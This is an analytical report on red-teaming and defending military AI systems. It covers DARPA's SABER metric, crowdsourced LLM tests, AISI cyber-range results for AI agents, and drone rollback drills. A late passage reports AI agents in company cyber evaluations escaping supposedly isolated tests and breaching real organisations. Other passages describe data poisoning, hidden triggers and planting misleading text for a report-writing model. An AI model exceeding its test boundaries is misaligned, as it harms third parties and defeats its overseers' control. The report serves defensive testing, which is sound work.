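SABER covers "discriminative" models, which interpret data, for instance by labelling an object or judging whether ground is safe to drive on. DARPA excluded generative models, which write text or make images. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kind of machine learning inside battlefield systems. This division of effort is sensible, but it means SABER will not assess the language model that writes reports at the fleet's headquarters.

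Another exclusion affects governability more directly. The red team may break into a computer to alter the AI's weights, but it may not take over the steering without going through the AI. DARPA also told bidders that it had no interest in cyber attacks on the blue team's command-and-control nodes. Forging a stop order or jamming a heartbeat signal therefore seems to fall outside the programme, although either could take all 200 of the invented drones out of use. The restriction keeps SABER focused on what is new about AI, and ordinary cyber testers may cover the rest. Because an enemy can attack both the recogniser and its off switch, an army still needs one campaign in which the red team may do the same.

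For SABER, DARPA chose recently developed systems that armed forces could deploy within one to three years, not systems already in service. The program's results will apply to a fielded system only if the version troops receive resembles the one the red team attacked.

### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA's measure is called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle that normally averages 10 metres a second averages 6 under attack, P is 0.6. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both on a scale from zero to one. The three weights, written θ, add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters in the setting. Lower values of P, T and C all raise the score, so damaging, fast and low-cost attacks score highest.

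Two very different attacks can earn the same score. With weights of one third each:

| | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging attack | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Cheap, fast attack | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The first attack cuts the vehicle's speed by 40% and the second by only 10%. Treating them alike makes some sense, since an enemy could use the second, cheaper attack on every vehicle in a convoy. DARPA says it wants the measure to show a range of useful trade-offs, with no single best attack.

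A worse problem is that an attack that does no damage can score higher than either attack in the table. If it also costs almost nothing and takes almost no time, its P is 1, its T and C are near zero, and its score is almost 3. Giving more weight to damage helps only partly. With weights of 0.6 for P and 0.2 each for T and C, the damaging attack scores 1.85, but doing nothing scores about 1.67, which is still higher than the cheap attack's 1.52.

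DARPA will decide how to scale time and cost after the first experiment in each exercise, and its choice may avoid this problem. A simple remedy would be to score only attacks that reduce performance by at least a set amount, such as 20%, and to report P, T and C alongside the combined figure.

The red team is supposed to raise ARTE by 10% over the baseline in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. If the damaging attack in the table were the baseline, and its time and cost stayed the same, the targets would require the following:

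| Experiment | Target ARTE | P needed | Vehicle's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 2.0 (baseline) | 0.60 | 6.0 m/s |
| Month 3 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 4.6 m/s |
| Month 6 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 3.5 m/s |
| Month 9 | 2.8 | 0.17 | 1.7 m/s |

The team could achieve a 40% improvement by bringing the vehicle nearly to a halt, or by cutting the time and cost of the attack by about 48% without slowing the vehicle any further. A reader could not tell from the 40% figure alone which had happened. A weak first experiment would make all three later targets easier to reach, and the weights may change between exercises, so the ground vehicle's score may not be comparable with the drone's.

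None of these targets measures how safe a vehicle is. Bastian called 1/ARTE a stand-in for operational security risk, but that number gets smaller as attacks get better, so it would make more sense as a measure of security. Even then, a low red-team score could mean either that the vehicle was robust or that the team attacked it poorly.

### No published results yet

DARPA does not appear to have published results from either exercise. It told bidders to expect a start in November 2025, but SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of a federal contract notice, lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. If February was the programme's first month, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. On that schedule, the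 red team would have completed two or three of its eight experiments by late November 2026.

In May, another contractor, the American software company Kitware (2026), announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The announcement described the planned work but gave no findings.

Many details may never become public. Participants in the exercises need Secret clearances, and the contractors need DARPA's approval before publishing anything. A list of successful attacks would help an enemy, so some secrecy is justified. DARPA could still disclose how often laboratory attacks failed in the field, and at which stage, without describing the attacks.

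DARPA intends the programme to produce a method that others can repeat. One of the expected users is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That office would also run the tests under the Coons–Reed bill, but it faces the proposed budget cut of two thirds. Even a good method will do little for systems in service if the office has too few people to use it.

### Crowds and language models

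The best-documented American military exercise on language models tested them for medical use. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran it with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three popular language models for possible use in summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the department's announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

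A crowd of clinicians is well suited to this work because a doctor will notice that a summary has left out an allergy, which a skilled hacker might miss. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the pilot was one of several programmes meant to bring "a wide variety of perspectives and disciplines" into AI assurance.

The figure of 800 is hard to interpret, though. The findings were potential faults, and the announcement did not give the number that could have harmed a patient. The fault rate also depends on how many prompts participants wrote. If 200 participants had written 50 prompts each, 800 findings would be a fault in 8% of them, compared with 40% if they had written ten each. Several participants may also have found the same fault.

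A crowd of testers can estimate how many faults it has missed from how often different testers find the same ones. In a hypothetical example, one group finds 60 distinct faults, a second group working separately finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's faults, so its 50 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the groups have found 80, so about 20 remain. The true number remaining is likely to be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy faults and miss the difficult ones.

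The pilot also differed from a simulated campaign. The participants examined uses that the department was considering, so they had no fielded system to attack, and they typed their questions directly into the models. An enemy would have no account at the invented fleet's headquarters, so to influence the model that writes its reports, he would have to plant misleading text in something the model reads, without making an officer suspicious. A campaign would test the clerks, document filters and approval rules along with the model.

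The department ran an earlier crowdsourced exercise in spring 2024 that paid cash for findings. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reported that the department expected the medical pilot to produce sets of test questions for judging future suppliers and tools. The army could use such questions to repeat a test on every new version of a model at little cost. They would catch old faults that returned but not new ones, and a supplier who obtained the questions could train its model to pass. Little is public about later exercises of this kind.

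### When an AI runs the campaign

Human red teams are scarce, and a long campaign takes them days or weeks. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, showed that language-model agents could carry out long simulated attacks by themselves. AISI had previously measured hacking skill with separate puzzles. But real attackers have to link dozens of steps across many computers, so AISI built "cyber ranges", artificial networks for practising complete attacks.

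One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 computers in four sections, and the agent begins without a password. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a cyber range, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at first completed it in two of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had yet completed a second range, Cooling Tower. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones had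 risen to three of ten.

With only ten attempts, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six. But to finish a 32-step chain 60% of the time, an agent has to complete each step about 98.4% of the time on average, including retries.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the ranges simulate small, undefended networks, as CyberScoop pointed out. A blue team that noticed the agent at step 12 could cut it off, and a military network should be harder to enter than these were. The ranges also contain no drones or recognisers, so they do not show that an agent could carry out the physical and electronic parts of a campaign. For example, after an agent stole a recogniser's weights, a person would still have to hang a cover on the launcher.

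The results show that the cyber part of a campaign is becoming cheap enough to repeat. An army could run one against a copy of its network after every update, while a human team might manage one a year. Its enemies can do the same. AISI also observed that a later version of the same model can change the estimate of what AI can do, so a network that resisted an agent in January may need retesting in June even if nobody has altered it.

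In January 2026 the company Seekr (2026) announced a US Army contract for AI agents that will look for weaknesses in aviation and missile systems and generate new ways to exploit them, so that human teams can imitate an enemy's tactics. The announcement, a sales document with no results, mentioned the Patriot and THAAD missile batteries as systems under threat. At DARPA, Bastian wants SABER to end with an agent that studies an AI system and recommends which attacks to try. People would then choose the attacks and carry them out, which seems wise while the attacks involve real vehicles.

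Agents running one model can quickly make a thousand attempts on a system, but these are not a thousand independent tests, because the model may miss the same vulnerability every time. A second model from another company, or a few people with different experience, may find more than another thousand runs would.

### What a failed attack proves

Twenty failed red-team attacks on the invented fleet would not show that it is secure. If the attempts are independent, 20 failures out of 20 still allow a success rate of up to 13.9% per attempt at 95% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to a stop command that works 20 times out of 20, which shows a reliability of only about 86%. The true success rate of the attacks may be far lower, but 20 attempts are too few to show it. An enemy can also keep trying, and at 13.9% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give him a 78% chance of at least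 one success.

The attempts must also be alike. If the 20 consisted of five physical attacks, five attacks on the AI itself, five cyber attacks and five electronic ones, the army would have only five failures of each kind, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 45% for that kind. But if the team drove the same covered lorry down the same road 20 times in one afternoon, the result would be closer to one test than 20. However many attempts fail, they give no evidence about an attack that the team did not think of.

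Investigators should ask where each attempt failed. If the team never got into the training archive, it never tested whether the fleet's engineers would notice poisoned images there. The archive's lock may be the only protection, and it won't stop an enemy who bribes a technician. To test the later stages, the army can let the team past the first stage after an agreed time and record this as assistance. For example, if the team has a 10% chance of getting in and an 80% chance of doing damage once inside, its overall chance of doing damage is 8%, but this rises to 80% if an insider gives it access.

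The army also has to test the red team. It could plant ten known weaknesses in a spare copy of the system without telling the team where they are. A clean report on the real fleet is then fairly reassuring if the team found nine of the planted weaknesses, but means little if it found only two.

A successful attack is easier to interpret, because even one proves that a weakness exists. But one success doesn't show how often the attack would work, or whether an enemy with less time and money could repeat it. The team should run the attack again in different weather, on other drones and with less inside information before the army decides how urgently to respond.

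A clean result also applies only to the release bundle that was tested, so the red team has to attack each new version. After a rollback, it should attack the restored version again, using whatever the enemy could have learned from a captured drone since the last test.

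## How the blue team responds and the cycle repeats

When a red team shows that a patterned cover hides a missile launcher from the invented fleet's drones, the weakness remains until the blue team repairs the recogniser. The blue team also has to notice unannounced attacks. Its steps, in order, are to log, detect, decide what caused the failure, contain it, repair it and test again.

### From the log to the retest

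The team can't investigate an output it never recorded. An ordinary network log lists logins, file changes and connections. The drones' log also needs the release bundle, the confidence score and the image behind every nomination. At 200 kilobytes an image, 24,000 nominations an hour come to about 5 gigabytes, which is easy to store but slow to send by radio, so the drones may have to keep their images until they land. They should also save a random sample of images in which the recogniser found nothing, because a launcher it misses produces no nomination.

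AI changes detection the most. Established military cyber defence looks for signs of a break-in, such as a stolen password in use at three in the morning, an unfamiliar program, or data flowing to a strange address. A launcher under a patterned cover produces none of these signs. The drone runs genuine software and its radio link works normally, but its recogniser classifies the launcher as a lorry with high confidence. A poisoned model is even harder to catch because the army's own engineers trained and signed it, so its hash and signature are correct.

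In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that a hidden trigger, like the yellow stripe in the earlier example, can survive standard safety measures, including red-teaming. The evidence comes from experiments, not from military systems in service.

The blue team therefore has to compare the recogniser's output with something independent of it, such as a radar track, a patrol's report or a person looking at the picture. Suppose a covered launcher appears in 60 images during a half-hour drive. If analysts check a random 1% of all images, they have a 45% chance of seeing at least one of the 60. Checking 5% raises the chance to 95% but takes five times as many people. The army could also drive a dummy launcher past its own drones every week and see whether the recogniser detects it.

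A cluster of mistakes may be an attack or an ordinary failure. Suppose that one such cluster in 20 is an attack. The team then finds that all the mistakes happened on one road, a pattern it would expect in 60% of attacks but only 5% of ordinary failures:

chance of an attack = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 39%

A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the chance to 88%. Engineers can look for one by replaying the stored images on a clean computer. If version 8 makes the same mistakes there, the cause is in the model or the scene. If it labels the images correctly, the cause is in the drone, and they should check it for tampering or a broken part.

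The commander should stop the recogniser without waiting to learn whether an error or an attack caused the failure, since a missed launcher is equally dangerous either way. An ordinary error may need only more training images, but after an attack, engineers also have to close the route the attacker used, check earlier versions for the same poisoning, and ask whether the enemy wants the army to roll back.

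Containment includes marking recent nominations as suspect, locking the training archive and copying the logs before a rollback overwrites them. The US Defense Department's office for developmental testing, DTE&A, wants systems to report enough about a cyber event for a person or machine to limit the damage during the mission as well as afterwards. An automated response is sensible for blocking a stolen password, but an enemy could exploit a machine that disables recognisers whenever it detects a possible attack.

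After the repair, the red team should repeat its attack and then vary it, because a recogniser retrained on 300 photographs of a green cover may still fail on a brown one. Engineers should also add the attack to a permanent set of tests for later versions.

### One complete drill

In a hypothetical drill, the red team must drive a dummy launcher ten kilometres without the fleet reporting it. The blue team knows only that an exercise will happen sometime this month.

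The launcher sets out at 09:00 under a patterned cover, and version 8 labels it a lorry. It arrives at 09:30, so the red team has achieved its goal. At 09:40 an analyst checking the random sample notices launch rails sticking out from under a vehicle labelled a lorry and calls the duty officer. The officer asks for more images, sees the same mistake in most of them, and at 09:52 tells the commander, who orders the recognisers switched off at once.

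Within a minute, 146 of the 150 connected drones confirm that their recognisers are off. The other four reject the order because their clocks have drifted, which makes the order look like an old recording. But the ground station has also cut off the recogniser heartbeat, so the recognisers on those four drones, and on any drone that lost contact just before the order, switch off by 09:58.

Engineers run 12 of the stored images through version 7, which finds the launcher in 11. Two officers sign the rollback at 10:20. Five drones fly with version 7 for an hour, and then the other connected drones switch. By noon, 141 of the 150 have confirmed that they hold the right files and have reproduced version 7's reference outputs. The other nine have no copy of version 7 because technicians had filled their spare storage with maps. As drones that were out of contact return, they switch too, and the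 total reaches 180 at 14:10 and 188 at 15:00.

At 15:30 the red team attacks again. Version 7 recognises the launcher under the patterned cover. The team then tries an older kind of net, and no drone reports the launcher. Version 8 had fixed that weakness, and the rollback has brought it back. The commander keeps version 7 on the drones, assigns analysts to watch the most likely roads, and asks for a version 9 that can handle both covers.

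The red team also retries four other attacks that the army had fixed, and all four fail. The results are:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first wrong output until someone recognises the fault | 40 minutes |
| Time to stop | From detection until the last recogniser is off | 18 minutes |
| Time to restore | From detection until 90% of the fleet is working on the intended version | 4 hours 30 minutes |
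| Version coverage | Drones that have confirmed the intended version ÷ all drones | 188 ÷ 200 = 94% |
| Recurrence | Repaired flaws that work again ÷ repaired flaws retested | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |

The staff should set these definitions before the drill. Otherwise, they could leave out the three drones that never came back into contact and the nine without a copy, and report coverage of 100%. They should also break down the times, as in the earlier delay calculation, where people took 12 of the 18 minutes needed to stop the fleet.

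An army that scored only the attack would record one red-team success in the morning and one in the afternoon, but would miss the four bad clocks and the nine missing copies. If version 8 had spotted the launcher at 09:01, the blue team would have won, nobody would have ordered a stop, and both faults would have stayed hidden until a real emergency. The exercise staff should therefore order a stop and a rollback in every drill, whether or not the attack works.

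Recovering quickly can matter more than stopping more attacks. Suppose one brigade defeats eight attacks out of ten but needs three days to restore its drones after each of the other two. It loses 144 hours of service. A brigade that defeats only six but recovers from each of the other four within four hours loses at most 16 hours.

### Separate teams, shared findings and the calendar

If the two teams work separately, the measured time to detect an attack is realistic, because the defenders do not know what is coming. But they learn about the attacks they missed only when the red team reports. If the report takes three months and the fleet gets a new version every month, engineers will be reading about version 8 while they maintain version 11.

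In purple teaming, the red and blue teams share findings during the exercise. The red team might demonstrate an attack at ten, the blue team might change a threshold at noon, and the red team might try again at two. This makes repairs quick, but the exercise can't measure how long the blue team would take to detect an attack unaided, because the red team has told it where to look. An army can get both quick repairs and a useful measure of detection time by keeping the teams apart for the first few days and then letting them share everything.

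The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs the US Defense Department's main programme of cyber exercises. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), purple teams at several commands have fixed vulnerabilities in near real time and received excellent feedback from the defenders. This feedback is encouraging, but it does not show that the repairs last.

A yearly exercise is too infrequent for a model that changes every month. The red team would never test 11 of the year's 12 versions, and a flaw introduced at a random time would go undetected for six months on average before the next exercise. It would be better to test after each update. Engineers could replay every recorded attack against each new version overnight, and hold a full exercise when they change the camera, the training archive or the supplier. Scheduled exercises still matter, because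 the enemy may find a new trick while the model stays the same.

The length of red-team tests matters as well as their frequency. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 explains that red teams given more than the usual one or two weeks can explore a network more stealthily and find subtler weaknesses. They can then hand their access to the team that attacks in the main exercise. DOT&E ran six of these long campaigns in fiscal 2025.

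The department has been slow to make testing routine. DOT&E has said that US Cyber Command needs regular tests of its main set of cyber tools, because there is too little data for even a preliminary judgement of how well they work together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including testing repeatedly and involving testers and users earlier. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

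### Do commands fix what red teams find?

The most hopeful published evidence comes from DOT&E, which reported in fiscal 2023 that commands "almost always" did better when it reassessed them. At several headquarters, defenders stopped more attacks before the red team reached its goal. But when attackers got past the outer defences, they generally succeeded.

DOT&E does not report how often repaired flaws recur. A command can improve by fixing six flaws out of ten while the other four still let an enemy in. The detailed results are secret, but publishing a total, such as that 60 of 400 repaired flaws could be exploited again, would reveal little.

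By fiscal 2025, DOT&E was finding that red teams were having more trouble getting into networks and staying there. Defences may have improved, or the red teams may have become weaker. Two years earlier, the office had reported that red teams had lost many of their experienced operators and would need years to replace them, and in 2025 it still wanted more resources for them. Planting known weaknesses, as suggested earlier for testing a red team, would help to tell these explanations apart.

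Navy ships also reported more of the red team's activity in 2025. DOT&E credits cyber defenders on board and the response plans they sent to crews before each assessment. This is progress, though a crew that has just received a plan is probably more alert than one months into a deployment. DOT&E still found gaps in how ships reported and classified incidents and in how the services shared intelligence about them.

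In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered realistic demonstrations that forces could keep fighting through a cyber attack, but DOT&E said in fiscal 2018 that these were not yet routine. The Defense Department inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) examined what happened to red-team findings. It told US Southern Command to rank every unrepaired vulnerability, fix the most dangerous at once and make a plan for the rest. In June 2026 that recommendation was still open, as were three others about how many red teams the department needs and what training and tools they should have. An open recommendation may mean unfinished paperwork, so it does not prove that the original vulnerabilities remain.

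All these findings concern networks. DOT&E lists 72 events for fiscal 2025, one of which was an assessment of AI and machine learning. The office also joined an event that paired attacking and defending AI tools, and held three working groups on methods. Public evidence does not yet show whether armed forces repair weaknesses in their AI models more or less reliably than those in their networks.

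### Keeping an exercise within its limits

Before a drill starts, exercise controllers, who belong to neither team, need the exercise isolated so that an attack cannot spread to outside systems. They also need a written scope that lists the targets, hours and effects they allow, and the authority to halt the drill with a signal that reaches both teams and every automated tool.

The drill on the invented fleet would need all of these. The dummy launcher must be marked in the data so that no one fires a missile at it. The red team must keep its own log so that defenders who find an intruder can tell within minutes whether it is part of the exercise. A real enemy could choose that day to attack, expecting everyone to blame the red team.

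Two AI companies lost control of such tests in 2026. From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

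On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company halted its external cyber evaluations.

These were company tests, but an army that uses agents as a red team could make the same mistakes. OpenAI learned what its agents had done four days after the victim published news of the attack. Controllers therefore need monitoring outside the test network to detect traffic leaving it, and a way to cut the connection that does not depend on the agents. They also need phone numbers for the organisations that an escaped attack might reach. A heartbeat would help too, since an agent that needs fresh permission every few minutes will stop if it loses contact with its controllers.

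Strict limits reduce what an exercise can reveal. DOT&E reports that commanders remain cautious about attacks that might spoil their training, and usually allow only controlled, low-impact effects. Some networks and subsystems were also off-limits to cyber testers during weapon tests in 2025, which DOT&E lists as a limitation of those tests. Of the 26 system evaluations that year, it judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. A red team can safely do more damage on a separate copy of the network, but the copy is useful only while it matches the real system. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was setting up a permanent test range for AI.

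### Who has to keep the cycle going

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains two sections of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 that could make some of this work routine. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, poisoned data and tampering. The department must apply it to contractors, while weighing the security benefits against the drawback of slowing AI down. A progress report was due on 16 June 2026. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted that the deadline had passed, but it is unclear whether Congress received the report.

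Section 1533 creates a team to write a common method for assessing AI models, including how to test them. The department had until 1 June 2026 to set up the team, which has until June 2027 to finish the method. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. By then, a fleet that takes a new version every month will have had about 24 since the act passed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways sensibly ask for more money for testing before the method is ready.

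The hypothetical fleet might escape the assessment because a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, and a recogniser on 200 drones might have only 60 analysts. Counting users suits office software but is a poor guide to how much harm a targeting tool can do. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

Someone also has to check the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026) shows that the number of posts had partially recovered to 45 by January 2026.

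The cyber exercise programme fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, whereas land warfare fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. An army's drones would probably need people from both. William LaPlante, a former head of acquisition at the department, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that expert testers are people "you can't just grab off the street" (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

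The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing and others had ended or merged, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route to fielding. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though Defense News notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case.

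DCAPES, an Air Force planning system, was among the programmes that left the list in July 2025. Its main operational test had relied on surveys and not produced enough data to judge whether the system worked well or could survive a cyber attack. The Air Force deployed it anyway and now updates it every quarter. DOT&E says the software is stable and wants another test organisation to keep assessing new releases. DCAPES is not described as an AI system, but a regularly updated recogniser could leave independent oversight in the same way.

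Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers a system's whole life, including its time in service, in November 2024. NATO's 2021 AI principles describe governability in nearly the same words as the American principles, and its revised 2024 strategy calls for a shared approach to testing. However, the members own most of the equipment, so NATO depends on them to test or withdraw a model. A NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn runs Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national blue teams defend simulated networks against a live red team. The exercise is good practice for people who may have to protect a training archive, but it is too infrequent to cover monthly updates.

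### Whether testing slows fielding too much

Hegseth has argued bluntly for speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. His January 2026 AI strategy added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument has force because soldiers can die while a useful tool is still in testing, and an enemy who updates faster will exploit the delay.

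Mieke Eoyang, a former defence official for cyber policy, argues in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that protections keep military AI useful. She accepts that some civilian limits make no sense for an army, but wants them replaced with limits that suit military missions. She also wants developers to move quickly during research, where they can find faults without disrupting ongoing operations.

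An invented calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose nine in ten new versions of the recogniser are good, and each good one finds five more launchers a week than the version it replaces. Delaying each release by a week for testing then means missing an average of 4.5 launchers per release. The tenth version is bad, finds 20 fewer launchers a week, and flies for three weeks before the army withdraws it. That means 60 missed launchers, or an average of six per release. If the tests catch 80% of bad versions, they prevent 4.8 of those six misses, which barely outweighs the 4.5 caused by the delay.

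A two-day test that caught as many would lead to the loss of only 1.3 launchers per release. Faster recovery changes the result even more. If the army could detect and withdraw a bad version within one week instead of three, the expected loss from bad versions would fall from six launchers to two, and the tests would save only 1.6. A week of testing would no longer be worthwhile, but two days still would. An army that practises stopping and restoring its models can therefore field new ones sooner.

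The calculation counts only launchers. If a bad version also marks ambulances as targets for armed drones, a rollback cannot undo the first strike, so a longer test is easier to justify.
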